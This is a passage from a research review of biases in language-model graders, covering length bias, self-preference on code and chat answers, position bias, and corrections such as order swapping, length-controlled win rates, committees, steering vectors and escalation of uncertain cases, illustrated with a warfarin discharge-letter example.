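|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 points |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 points |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five, could not distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones of about the same length, so its 84% on verbose answers reflects their length rather than any skill at mathematics. The four newer models were biased against long answers. Their developers had chosen training data to discourage a preference for length, and Fein and colleagues conclude that this can go too far, so that a model prefers a concise wrong answer to a wordy correct one. Some of the penalty for long answers may have been justified, since a small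 model asked to triple the length of a solution may also make it harder to follow.

Skywork-Llama-8B penalised verbosity in the mathematics test, but its scores correlated positively with length (0.27) on RewardBench 2, which contains answers to many kinds of question. DeBERTa's correlation was 0.61. These correlations are across answers to different questions, and some questions need longer answers than others. When Fein and colleagues compared 64 answers to the same question, the correlation averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value across the five models.

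Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, padded the wrong answer instead, so that a bias toward length would lower the grader's score. Their grader, a small open model called Qwen 3 4B, scored 73.9 out of 100 when it answered directly and 83.5 when it reasoned first. On the harder conversational questions, it scored 59.5 and 71.9, respectively.

Reasoning reduced this grader's bias toward padding, whereas Soumik's step-by-step prompt increased that bias in two graders. Both results can hold because the tasks differ. Working through a problem can reveal that an answer is wrong, whatever its length, but when two answers are equally correct, it may give the grader more reasons to credit the longer one.

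### From GPT-4 to the current models

Earlier studies mostly found that graders preferred longer text. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) summarises research from 2023 reporting that reward models could learn to score longer answers higher even when the extra text didn't help. Saito and colleagues (2023) and Dubois and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 favoured longer answers of comparable quality. The work by Dubois and colleagues led to a widely used length adjustment for chatbot rankings. Other research from 2024 attributed most of the advantage of longer answers to their additional information, which suggests that the preference was not all bias.

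Newer models no longer all have the same length bias. Some favour longer text, some show little preference under a simple prompt, and several recent reward models penalise longer text. A correction that subtracts points for length would therefore make some graders worse. *Audio Judge* (Manakul, Gan and colleagues, 2025) also found significant length bias in models that grade spoken answers.

The evidence is thinnest for the newest models. Soumik ran the controlled pairs between April and June 2025, and the newest grader was Claude Sonnet 4, released that May. For GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all released in early 2026, the only evidence in these studies is the MT-Bench correlations, with reasoning switched off or shortened in the OpenAI and Google models. None of the studies covers a model released after March 2026.

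The controlled tests of general-purpose graders also used pairs, while an organisation screening its own documents will usually score them one at a time. The organisation can test for length bias by scoring a sample of documents, padding them without changing the facts, and scoring them again. A person should check the padded versions before they are scored, because a changed fact, such as a different dose, could also affect the score.

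## Do graders favour their own writing?

Suppose the model that wrote Text A of the warfarin instructions also grades both texts, and picks A. Text B doubles the dose, so the choice is correct and doesn't show whether the model favours its own writing. Now suppose the model that wrote Text B picks B. That choice is wrong, but the model may have missed the doubled dose, and might have missed it in anyone's text. To establish self-preference bias, researchers have to rule out both that the grader's text is better and that the grader can't tell which text is better.

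### From win rates to gold labels

The simplest measure is how often a grader picks its own answer over another model's. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) showed how this win rate can be misleading. Two models, Qwen2.5-72B from Alibaba and Llama 3.1 70B from Meta, answered the same requests and then judged the pairs of answers. For comparison, the researchers combined the verdicts of three other models into a "gold" label for each pair.

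| Grader | Wins it gave its own answers | Wins under the gold labels | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 52.3% | 54.5% | −2.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 50.0% | 45.5% | +4.5 points |

Compared with the gold labels, Llama looks biased towards its own answers and Qwen does not. Qwen gave its own answers fewer wins than they deserved. By win rate alone, Qwen looks slightly biased and Llama looks neutral.

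The difference in the last column, which the paper calls the DBG score, depends on the opponent as well as the grader. As with position bias, self-preference of the same strength changes fewer verdicts when the gap in quality is wide. In the paper's model, a bias that raises the win rate from 50% to 62% against an equal opponent raises it only from 95% to 97% against a much weaker one. DBG scores are therefore comparable only between graders with similar opponents.

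The gold labels also contain errors. On 100 pairs, they matched human verdicts 74% of the time, although the overall win rates were close (66% and 63%). The labels are more reliable for estimating averages than for judging individual pairs.

A more serious problem is that a grader can get a high DBG score by guessing. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a tiny model, scored 41.7 points against Llama 3.1 70B. If its answers deserved to win about 8% of the time, choosing winners by coin flip would have produced that score. Chen and colleagues concluded that larger models have less self-preference bias, but the larger models may only be better at grading.

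### Comparing a bad answer with an equally bad one

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks with checkable answers. Stronger models preferred their own answers more often, but largely because those answers were right. Harmful cases, in which a grader prefers its own wrong answer, persisted mainly where the grader had done badly on the task itself.

Separating the questions where a grader's own answer is better from those where it is worse prevents errors in opposite directions from cancelling out. Suppose a grader's own answer is better on 70 questions out of 100 and worse on the other 30. It picks its own answer on 63 of the 70 and 12 of the 30. The total is 75, only five more than the correct number, even though the grader wrongly picked its own answer on 40% of the questions where that answer was worse.

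Even 40% need not mean favouritism. A grader that couldn't solve a problem may also fail to recognise the right solution, whoever wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested for this with matched answers. Whenever a grader's own answer was worse than a reference answer, they looked for another model's answer to the same question that was also worse than the reference. The grader compared each of the two with the reference, in both orders. Its self-preference on question x is then

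Δs(x) = s(own answer against reference) − s(other model's answer against reference),

where s is the probability that the grader votes against the reference. If the grader gives its own bad answers 40% of its vote and other models' bad answers 35%, the surplus is five points.

Roytburg and colleagues applied this test to four earlier studies: *Beyond the Surface*, *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, a reading-comprehension study by Mahbub and Feng (2025), and a news-summary experiment by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) that linked self-preference to self-recognition. In all, they tested 16 models on nine datasets. The table gives simple averages over their results for each combination of grader and dataset.

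| Task | Combinations | Vote for own worse answer | Surplus over matched answers | Surplus still significant |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mathematics, code, multiple choice | 33 | 40% | +4.4 points | 16 |
| Chat, translation, truthfulness | 14 | 36% | +7.2 points | 11 |
| Reading comprehension | 3 | 33% | −2.5 points | 1 |
| News summaries | 4 | 48% | −20.7 points | 0 |

The paper's abstract and main text describe its two headline figures differently, but the detailed results show what each figure means. The 51% is the share of combinations (28 of 54) in which the surplus remained statistically significant. The 89.6% is the share of measured self-preference that the matched answers removed, averaged over the 50 combinations other than news summaries. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) interprets the second figure the same way, as the part due to graders'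 uncertainty.

That 10% makes the remaining bias sound smaller than it is. Before the correction, a grader scores zero only if it rejects every one of its own worse answers, so the correction removes a larger share of the score when graders are weaker. Percentage points are more informative. Over the same 50 combinations, graders gave their own worse answers 39% of the vote on average, about five points more than they gave matched answers. The difference averaged ten points in the 28 significant combinations and reached 23 for Llama 3.3 70B on multiple-choice questions.

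The matched answers also changed which models looked biased. On chat requests, Qwen2.5-0.5B gave worse answers half its vote whether they were its own or another model's, as a guessing grader would. Qwen2.5-32B gave its own worse answers only 22% of its vote, but that was 12 points more than it gave the matched answers. With this comparison, larger models tended to show more self-preference, although some of the figures rest on few cases. Qwen2.5-72B's 20-point surplus in mathematics, for example, is based on 20 wrong answers.

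The two answers were only roughly "equally bad", since all we know is that both were worse than the reference. This could explain the strange result for news summaries, where GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 appeared to be biased against their own summaries. The matched summaries came from newer models, such as Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3 for GPT-4, and may simply have been better. Panickssery and colleagues' finding therefore did not hold up in this test, but the test controlled for quality only roughly.

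Most of the graders date from 2024 or earlier, and the newest, Llama 4 Scout, came out in April 2025. A stronger grader should guess less often, so the comparison with matched answers should account for less of its apparent self-preference.

### Criteria that a program can check

Pombal and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on work that a program could mark. Twelve models wrote responses to two benchmarks and graded one another's. IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions such as "no commas", and the grader had to decide whether each response followed each instruction. The researchers also used 177 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, with 5,685 tests, and the grader had to decide whether each program would pass each test.

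Let O(J, G) be the share of model G's failures that grader J wrongly passes. The overestimation ratio for J is

R(J) = O(J, J) / average of O(J, G) over models G from other families.

A ratio of 1 means the grader is as lenient with its own failures as with those of unrelated models. The table shows eight of the twelve graders on LiveCodeBench.

| Grader | Accuracy | Own failures passed | Unrelated models' failures passed | Ratio (95% interval) |
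|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.15 (16.57–24.58) |
| GPT-oss-120B | 91% | 19.9% | 3.3% | 5.97 (4.91–7.18) |
| Qwen 3 4B | 67% | 28.8% | 13.0% | 2.21 (2.03–2.42) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95% | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.78 (1.58–1.99) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92% | 38.0% | 22.3% | 1.71 (1.57–1.85) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79% | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.34 (1.30–1.38) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77% | 52.3% | 50.9% | 1.03 (0.97–1.08) |
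| Qwen 3 235B | 65% | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.83 (0.62–1.07) |

GPT-5's ratio of 20 is so high because it hardly ever passed failures that weren't its own, not because it was usually wrong about its own code. Its programs failed 337 of the 5,685 tests, and it wrongly passed 128 of those failures, which is 38% of its failures but only about 2% of its verdicts on its own work. Llama 4 Maverick has a ratio of only 1.34, yet it passed 78% of its own failures, twice GPT-5's rate.

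The 97% accuracy is just as easy to misread. It covers roughly 68,000 verdicts on code by all twelve models, and only 0.5% of them concern failures in GPT-5's own code. GPT-5 detected about 98% of the failures in unrelated models' code but 62% of those in its own, so someone who validated it only on other models' programs would greatly overestimate how many of its own failures it catches.

Eight of the twelve ratios were significantly above 1. But the confidence intervals are probably too narrow, because Pombal and colleagues resampled individual verdicts, and tests of the same faulty program tend to fail together.

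GPT-5's failures may also be harder to spot than other models', since it solves the easier problems. Pombal and colleagues therefore grouped programs by how accurately all twelve graders judged them. GPT-5's ratio was 13.7, 14.7 and 7.4 in the three harder groups they report. In the easiest group, GPT-5 passed none of its own failures. GPT-oss-120B's ratio fell to 1.1 in one of the harder groups, and its interval there included 1.

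They also compared GPT-5 with one model at a time, using only tests that both had failed (209 to 247 per comparison). GPT-5's ratio was 5.5 against Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7.1 against GPT-oss-120B and 12.3 against Qwen 3 235B. This method resembles the matched-answer test of Roytburg and colleagues, and here a large excess remains in a much stronger grader. However, two programs can fail the same test for different reasons, so GPT-5's errors may still have been subtler.

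The evidence from IFEval is much weaker. Eleven of the twelve ratios were above 1, but none exceeded 1.5, and only two were clearly significant. GPT-5 failed just 32 instructions and, as grader, wrongly passed seven of them, which gives a ratio of 1.47 with an interval from 0.48 to 2.53.

### Answers of equal quality

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied pairs of equally good answers, because graders often have to choose between two acceptable ones. Twenty models answered 100 everyday requests. Two others, GPT-5-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer from 0 to 10, and the researchers treated two answers as equal if their average scores differed by at most 0.25.

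Yang and colleagues showed each grader its own answer beside an equally good one, in both orders. They calculated how often the grader picked its own answer both times, then subtracted a baseline rate. To get the baseline, they used pairs written by other models, designated one answer in each pair, and calculated how often the grader picked that answer both times.

| Grader | Picked own answer | Baseline | Self-preference |
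|---|---:|---:|---:|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +0.307 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6% | 34.1% | +0.226 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56.8% | 41.6% | +0.152 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | +0.024 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.7% | 0.7% | −0.001 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11.9% | 27.1% | −0.151 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −0.229 |

Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three scored close to zero. A score near zero can reflect position bias rather than fairness. Llama 3.2 3B almost never picked the same answer in both orders, so it seems to have chosen mostly by position. To exclude such graders, Yang and colleagues also tested each model on pairs with a large gap in quality. Of the thirteen models that chose the better answer at least 80% of the time, six favoured themselves by more than 0.08, four favoured others by more than 0.08, and three fell in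 between.

The baseline corrects only for position bias, and can't remove a grader's general preferences for style and length as Yang and colleagues argue. Either answer in a baseline pair can be the designated one, so whatever the grader's preferences, the baseline should equal half the share of pairs on which its verdict stays the same when the answers swap positions. If Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote short answers and preferred long ones, it would get a negative score without treating its own work unfairly. Comparing its verdicts with other graders' verdicts on the same pairs would help to separate its general preferences from bias for or against its own work.

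Models also produced the labels that mark answers as equal in quality. Three experts sorted 1,000 of the answers into groups of similar quality, and their grouping agreed with the automatic labels on 79.8% of pairs, which the researchers had chosen to be close in quality. The breakdown by type of request is harder to trust, because a reasoning version of Qwen 3 235B scores 0.124 overall but between 0.34 and 0.54 on the three types that make up 86% of the requests.

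A model's bias can change direction with the task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was too lenient with its own faulty code in Pombal and colleagues' tests, but it usually chose another model's answer in Yang and colleagues' pairwise comparisons. Gemma 3 27B treated its own faulty code much as it treated other models' faulty code, but it favoured its own chat answers. These results are compatible because a model's leniency towards its own faulty code is separate from a preference for its own prose. Leniency matters more for critical errors, and a test on equally good answers does not measure it. None of the studies covers a model released in 2026.

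### Recognition, familiarity or shared mistakes?

One proposed explanation is that graders recognise their own text. Panickssery and colleagues found in 2024 that models better at identifying their own writing also favoured it more. Pombal and colleagues asked nine open-weight graders whether they had written each response. On LiveCodeBench, the overestimation ratio for a grader's own programs was 1.88 when it correctly said it had written them and 0.72 when it said it had not. On IFEval, the difference was small (1.16 and 1.09).

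The LiveCodeBench result supports a link between recognition and leniency, but it doesn't show that recognition causes the leniency. A grader that tends to identify any program it rates highly as its own would produce the same pattern.

Roytburg and colleagues found that graders were about as uncertain when judging their own bad answers as when judging matched ones, which is some evidence against recognition. But they measured uncertainty by entropy, which doesn't show which answer a grader prefers. A grader that votes 70% for its own answer has the same entropy as one that votes 70% against it, so graders can be equally uncertain in both cases and still favour their own answers.

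Familiarity may also explain self-preference. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, and a model's own writing usually has low perplexity for it. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) attributed self-preference to a general bias toward low-perplexity text. If so, a grader should favour its own text no more than equally predictable text by others. Among the most predictable quarter of responses, Pombal and colleagues still found a ratio of 1.48 on LiveCodeBench (interval 1.10 to 2.61), but 0.94 on IFEval. Familiarity therefore doesn't seem to explain the whole effect on code. The less predictable responses include too few of the graders' own to help settle the question.

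Style probably contributes to self-preference. When Chen and colleagues had another model rewrite both answers in the same lively style, Llama 3.1 8B's DBG score fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. The new style could have made the grader's own text harder for it to recognise, less familiar, or both.

Several graders favoured related models' code on LiveCodeBench, although neither explanation requires this. Claude Haiku 4.5's ratio was 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4.5's code and 1.71 for its own. GPT-oss-120B, which like GPT-5 comes from OpenAI, wrongly passed about 30% of GPT-5's failures, compared with 20% of its own and 3% of unrelated models'. Authorship can't explain its leniency towards GPT-5. Shared training may have given the two models similar habits, although GPT-5's subtler errors could account for part of the difference. Chen and colleagues also found that training two different models on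 the same data reduced self-preference in both. But leaving related models out of the matched answers made little difference for the older models that Roytburg and colleagues tested.

Related models may also make the same mistakes. A model that misreads the warfarin order as "twice a day" will write Text B, and it may misread the order the same way when it grades Text B. It would then pass the error no matter who wrote the text, but the error is most likely to appear in its own writing or a related model's.

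Roytburg and colleagues partly tested this by matching answers that reached the same wrong conclusion. For most graders, the surplus was then close to zero or negative. For Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.3 70B, it was still between 8 and 13 points, so a shared wrong answer cannot fully explain the surplus for these larger models. They may have recognised their own text or found their own faulty reasoning more convincing than another model's, and hiding the author's name would not prevent either.

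## Can the biases be corrected without people?

Most of the proposed corrections need no human labels, only extra calls to a model or some arithmetic on verdicts already collected.

### Swapping, shuffling and subtracting the effect of order

The usual remedy for position bias is to judge each pair in both orders, keep the verdict if the two runs agree, and record a tie if they don't. This doubles the number of judgments. Suppose a grader compares two sets of warfarin instructions, one with the right dose and one with double that dose, and always picks whichever comes first. The two runs disagree, so the pair is recorded as a tie. This removes the advantage of position, but the right dose and the double dose are now rated as equally good. The tie indicates that order decided the verdict, but not which text is better.

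Swapping can turn a wrong winner into a tie, but never into the right winner. It can therefore improve agreement with people only on pairs that people also call ties. Soumik tried it with five graders on 400 MT-Bench pairs, 24% of which people had called ties, and agreement rose by 0.7 to 4.7 points. On LLMBar, a benchmark in which one answer is clearly better and the other is superficially appealing, agreement fell by 1.5 to 11.1 points. LLMBar has no ties, so apart from random variation between runs, agreement could only fall. Wrong verdicts that became ties also don't raise the LLMBar scores, although they would help a clinic that sends every tie to a doctor.

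When a grader scores a single text against a rubric that describes each score, there is no second text to swap, so Xu and colleagues shuffled the order of the score descriptions and averaged the results. They compared the ten balanced orderings from their bias test with ten random orderings and ten runs of one fixed order. Random orderings did about as well as balanced ones. Balanced orderings matched human ratings better than the fixed order in 8 of 12 combinations of grader and dataset, mainly for the most biased graders, and raised the correlation with those ratings by at most 0.083. Where shuffling helped, five orderings achieved about 85% of the gain from ten.

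Simpler changes to the prompt reduced the bias less. Telling the grader to ignore the order of the options left the bias almost unchanged, while adding reference examples for the two ends of the scale reduced it by about a third. Shuffling the scores doesn't correct for the order of the criteria, which need to be shuffled separately.

A third approach estimates the pull of position and subtracts it. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, give each competing text or model a score *s* and each grader an order term *b*. The logarithm of the odds that the grader picks *i* over *j* is

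- sᵢ − sⱼ + b when *i* comes first
- sᵢ − sⱼ − b when *i* comes second.

This resembles the formula from *BayesJudge*, except that each competitor keeps the same score in all its comparisons. DIAL can therefore often estimate *b* even if each pair appears in only one order. Suppose a grader sees A before B, B before C, and C before A. The log odds that the first text wins are s_A − s_B + b, s_B − s_C + b and s_C − s_A + b. Adding the three cancels the scores and leaves 3b. If the first text wins 73% of the time in each comparison, all three log odds are about 1, so *b* is about 1. But if a new model's answers always come before the reference answers, *b* is always added to the new model's advantage, and no calculation can separate the two.

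Subtracting an order term gives a different result from averaging the two orders. With b = 2 and a true advantage of 1 for Text A, the grader picks A 95% of the time when it comes first and 27% when it comes second. The average is 61%, but without position bias the grader would pick A 73% of the time. Averaging keeps the preferred text ahead but understates the preference, and the understatement grows with position bias.

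To study the method, Cai and colleagues collected over 410,000 judgements from 21 graders, covering both orders. The method's weak point is its assumption that a grader's order term is the same for every pair. Claude Haiku 4.5's position bias was about ten times as large on news summaries as on MT-Bench, so an organisation would need to estimate the term on its own task. Subtracting the term leaves the grader's own preference, which may still be wrong. DIAL's second stage uses a limited number of human comparisons to adjust for that.

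### Adjusting for length

Dubois and colleagues designed their 2024 length adjustment for AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a grader compares each chatbot's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. They fit a logistic regression to the verdicts:

log odds of a win = θ + φ · tanh(d / σ) + ψ · γ

Here θ is the chatbot's overall advantage, *d* is the difference in length between its answer and the baseline's, and σ is the standard deviation of those differences. The tanh function levels off, so a few extremely long answers can't dominate. The last term accounts for the difficulty of each instruction (γ), which may affect the two models differently (ψ). Setting the length term to zero and averaging the predicted wins over all instructions gives the length-controlled win rate. The adjustment takes almost no extra work because it reuses the grader's existing verdicts.

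The adjustment may also remove credit for completeness. If θ is 0.2 and the chatbot's longer answers typically add 0.8 to the log odds, then, ignoring the last term, its win rate is about 73% before the adjustment and 55% after. If half of the 0.8 was deserved, because the longer answers included warnings that the baseline left out, the fair figure would be about 65%. The regression can't separate deserved from undeserved credit, because both appear as wins for longer answers.

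Since φ comes from the grader's own verdicts, it can be negative for a grader that penalises long answers, which makes the method safer than deducting a fixed number of points. But the method corrects a chatbot's average over many answers, so it doesn't help decide whether a particular discharge letter should pass.

### Other graders and committees

One remedy for self-preference is to use a grader from another model family, so that no model grades its own text. However, Pombal and colleagues note that most models are probably related to some degree, through similar training data or training on one another's outputs. An unrelated grader may also be worse. Gemma 3 27B, for instance, showed almost no self-preference on code but marked about half of all failures as passes.

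A committee takes a majority vote among several graders and costs as much as all of them combined. Pombal and colleagues formed one from five model families and recalculated each member's overestimation ratio on LiveCodeBench, using the committee's verdicts in place of the member's own. A ratio of 1 means the committee passes the member's failures as often as those of unrelated models.

| Member | Ratio, own verdicts | Ratio, committee's verdicts |
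|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | 20.15 | 4.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.78 | 1.29 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.34 | 0.48 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.03 | 0.41 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.83 | 0.95 |

Four of the ratios fell significantly, but GPT-5's failures were still about four times as likely to pass as those of unrelated models. On IFEval, none of the reductions was statistically significant.

Self-preference alone cannot explain the excess that remains for GPT-5. A faulty program needs three votes to pass, and GPT-5 has only one, so every faulty GPT-5 program that passed must also have received votes from at least two graders from other families. GPT-5's failures are probably harder to spot. The low ratios for Gemma and Llama fit this explanation, since a committee would easily catch mistakes that are more obvious.

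Pombal and colleagues attribute the benefit of committees mainly to high-quality members. They base this on a regression over 2,497 possible committees, but the regression predicts the average of the members' individual ratios, not the committee's ratio after a vote. That average also rises with the members' accuracy. The regression therefore can't establish which committees reduce self-preference most.

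### Structured evaluation and steering

Yang and colleagues kept the same grader but had it pick the better of two answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The answer that wins at least three of the five wins overall. The idea is that a familiar style should sway five specific choices less easily than one general impression. The longer verdicts cost more to produce.

They tested this on four models with strong self-preference and report an average reduction of 31.5%. Most of it came from LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose bias fell by 69.9%, from 0.307 to about 0.09. The average reduction for the other three works out at roughly 10% or 19%, depending on how the researchers calculated the overall average. One of those three, Gemma 3 12B, had failed the study's test of whether a model can recognise a clearly better answer.

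Deciding by majority over five dimensions is also risky when one dimension matters most. Text B of the warfarin instructions, which contains the double dose, could lose on accuracy and logic but still win three to two on relevance, depth and clarity.

Asking the grader to reason more is not a reliable substitute for human review. Yang and colleagues found that having the grader explain itself before deciding sometimes increased self-preference slightly. Pombal and colleagues found that explicit reasoning settings raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on IFEval from 84% to 92%, but its overestimation ratio also rose from 0.98 to about 1.6, though the confidence intervals overlap.

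Activation steering changes a model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer produces as the model processes text. In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) looked for a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that would make Llama 3.1 8B less biased when added to the activations at one layer. One method was to average the difference in activations between unbiased and biased verdicts, and the other was to search for a vector that made the unbiased verdict more likely.

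Llama compared its own summaries of news articles with summaries by GPT-3.5, and a majority vote of three other models determined which was better. The table shows how often each intervention reversed Llama's original choice. A perfect correction would score 100% in the first column and 0% in the other two. "Labelled" means that the prompt identified which summary was Llama's.

| Intervention | Wrongly chose its own | Rightly chose its own | Rightly chose the other |
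|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Averaged vector, labelled | 97% | 93% | 20% |
| Averaged vector, unlabelled | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Optimised vector, labelled | 23% | 78% | 83% |
| Optimised vector, unlabelled | 97% | 47% | 50% |
| Retraining on preferred choices | 49% | 11% | 8% |

The averaged vectors reversed nearly all of both the unjustified and the justified choices. They mostly made Llama choose the other summary, regardless of which was better. Retraining corrected half of the unjustified choices and did much less damage. A reminder in the prompt to avoid self-preference corrected none. Steering adds little to the running cost, but it requires access to a model's internals, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer for their leading models.

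### Nine strategies compared

Soumik compared nine strategies, including a minimal prompt as the baseline. The others included swapping, a five-criterion rubric, step-by-step reasoning, votes among several runs or several models, and combinations of these. The table shows agreement with the human or reference labels for the baseline and three of the others. The combined strategy puts a rubric and step-by-step reasoning in one prompt and runs it in both orders.

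| Grader and benchmark | Baseline | Swap | Step by step | Combined |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| **MT-Bench** | | | | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 66.2% | 65.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 65.2% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 65.4% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 66.0% | 69.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 65.5% | 71.0% |
| **LLMBar** | | | | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.5% | 76.0% | 83.5% | 76.5% |
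| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.0% | 70.0% | 87.0% | 78.0% |
| GPT-4o | 73.4% | 62.3% | 76.4% | 65.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.5% | 60.0% | 70.5% | 53.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.0% | 78.5% | 83.0% | 81.0% |

With the rubric included, Soumik made 20 comparisons with the baseline on MT-Bench. At the usual 5% threshold, about one would look significant even if no strategy worked, so Soumik applied the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which makes the threshold stricter. Three gains remained significant in a regression that allows for differences between pairs: the combined strategy for Claude (+11.5 points) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (+7.5), and step-by-step reasoning for Claude (+7.3). A simpler test, which counts the verdicts each strategy corrected or spoiled, confirmed only the two gains from the combined strategy. For Claude, that strategy corrected 69 verdicts and spoiled 23.

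The best strategy depended on the model and the task. No strategy significantly helped Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-4o on MT-Bench. The combined strategy gave Llama its best result on MT-Bench but its worst on LLMBar, 13 points below the baseline. Step-by-step reasoning was the only strategy that never lowered agreement.

Soumik's headline claim is that Gemini 2.5 Flash with the combined strategy, at about $0.001 per verdict, outperformed Claude Sonnet 4's best result, at about $0.015. The gap is only 1.5 points, and each figure has a margin of error of about five points either way, so it is safer to conclude that the cheaper grader did about as well.

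These gains in agreement don't necessarily mean less bias. Claude's baseline problem on MT-Bench was largely misplaced ties. It declared 98 ties, almost as many as people did, but often on different pairs. Step-by-step reasoning cut the number to 14. Reasoning also reduced Claude's preference for markdown from 0.68 to 0.49, which is still strong. No strategy consistently reduced the preference for longer text.

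### Escalating uncertain cases

An organisation can accept the confident verdicts and send the rest to a stronger grader or a person, instead of trying to correct every verdict. One sign of uncertainty is a verdict that changes when the two answers are swapped. In Soumik's MT-Bench test, swapping created new ties on about 8 to 17% of pairs, depending on the grader, which gives a rough idea of the extra work. Disagreement within a committee of graders is another. Pombal and colleagues found less self-preference on IFEval after removing the criteria on which graders often disagreed.

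In *Trust or Escalate* (2025), Jung, Brahman and Choi add a formal guarantee to this idea. The user chooses a target, such as 95% agreement with people. The method uses a sample of pairs that people have labelled to find a confidence level above which the grader meets the target. Pairs below that level go to a stronger grader with its own threshold, and if no grader is confident enough, the system gives no verdict. If new pairs resemble the labelled sample, then with a probability the user also chooses, the accepted verdicts will agree with people at least as often as the target. The method reduces the need for people, but they must still label the sample.

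The guarantee covers average agreement among the accepted verdicts, not the detection rate for critical errors, which can be zero while the guarantee holds. In the earlier example, 20 of 1,000 documents have a critical error. Suppose the same kind of guarantee applies to pass-or-flag verdicts, and the grader passes 900 documents with high confidence, including all 20 with errors. It is right about 880 of the 900, or 97.8%, which meets a 95% target. The other 100 documents go to a person, who finds nothing seriously wrong with them. Escalation catches errors only when the grader's confidence is low, and misreading the warfarin order would give it no reason to be less confident about Text B.

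### Errors that graders share

Voting has a similar limit, because it cannot catch errors that every grader misses. If five graders each miss 30% of critical errors, and their misses are independent, a majority will miss about 16%. With 25 such graders, the figure falls below 2%. But if every grader misses the same 20% of errors, and each independently misses one in eight of the rest, then each still misses 30% overall and a majority of five misses about 21%. Adding more graders of this kind cannot bring the figure below 20%.

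Pombal and colleagues found evidence that the leading graders of the five families share errors. They looked at cases in which every model's work had failed, so the right verdict was always "fail". Any agreement beyond chance must therefore come from graders passing the same failures. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which works for more than two raters and, like kappa, is zero when raters agree only as often as chance predicts. Alpha was 0.154 on LiveCodeBench and 0.308 on IFEval, although the IFEval figure comes from only 60 cases.

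The graders' errors were therefore correlated but not identical, so a committee removes some of them but not all. Readers can't identify the remaining errors from the votes alone. If all five graders overlook the second warfarin tablet, Text B passes by five votes to none, as a correct document would.

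## What do the biases do to high-stakes documents?

An organisation that screens documents usually acts only on whether a score clears a pass mark, so a bias does harm when it moves a document's score from one side of the mark to the other.

### From a small shift to a wrong decision

Suppose a hospital passes every discharge letter that scores above a fixed mark and sends the rest to a doctor. Among letters with a serious flaw, the scores follow a normal distribution, and 10% of them exceed the mark. The top tenth of a normal distribution begins 1.28 standard deviations above the mean, so the mark must lie there. Now suppose the grader favours certain letters and adds 0.3 standard deviations to their scores. For those letters the mark is only 0.98 standard deviations above the mean, and about 16% of the flawed ones exceed it. In symbols,

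miss rate = 1 − Φ(z − δ),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x, z is the distance from the flawed letters' mean to the mark, and δ is the shift, both in standard deviations. The rarer the misses were to begin with, the larger the proportional increase. The same shift turns a miss rate of 30% into 41%, but it doubles a miss rate of 2%.

A shift of 0.3 standard deviations is not extreme. If scores on a five-point scale have a standard deviation of one point, it equals 0.3 points, about as much as Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues saw when they reordered the criteria in a prompt.

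An overall average can hide the bias, because only some letters benefit from it. If the grader's own model family drafted a fifth of the letters, the average shift across all letters would be 0.06 standard deviations and the overall miss rate would be 11.3%. About 11 of every 100 flawed letters would pass instead of 10, a difference that would be hard to notice. If the hospital then moved all its drafting to that family, the miss rate would rise to 16%, even with the same grader and pass mark. The same arithmetic applies to a grader that favours long letters, which often concern the patients with the most complicated histories.

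Raising the mark by 0.3 standard deviations would bring the favoured letters back to a 10% miss rate. But the higher mark would also apply to everyone else's letters. If the grader had been flagging 10% of the sound ones, it would then flag 16%.

### Scores on medical questions

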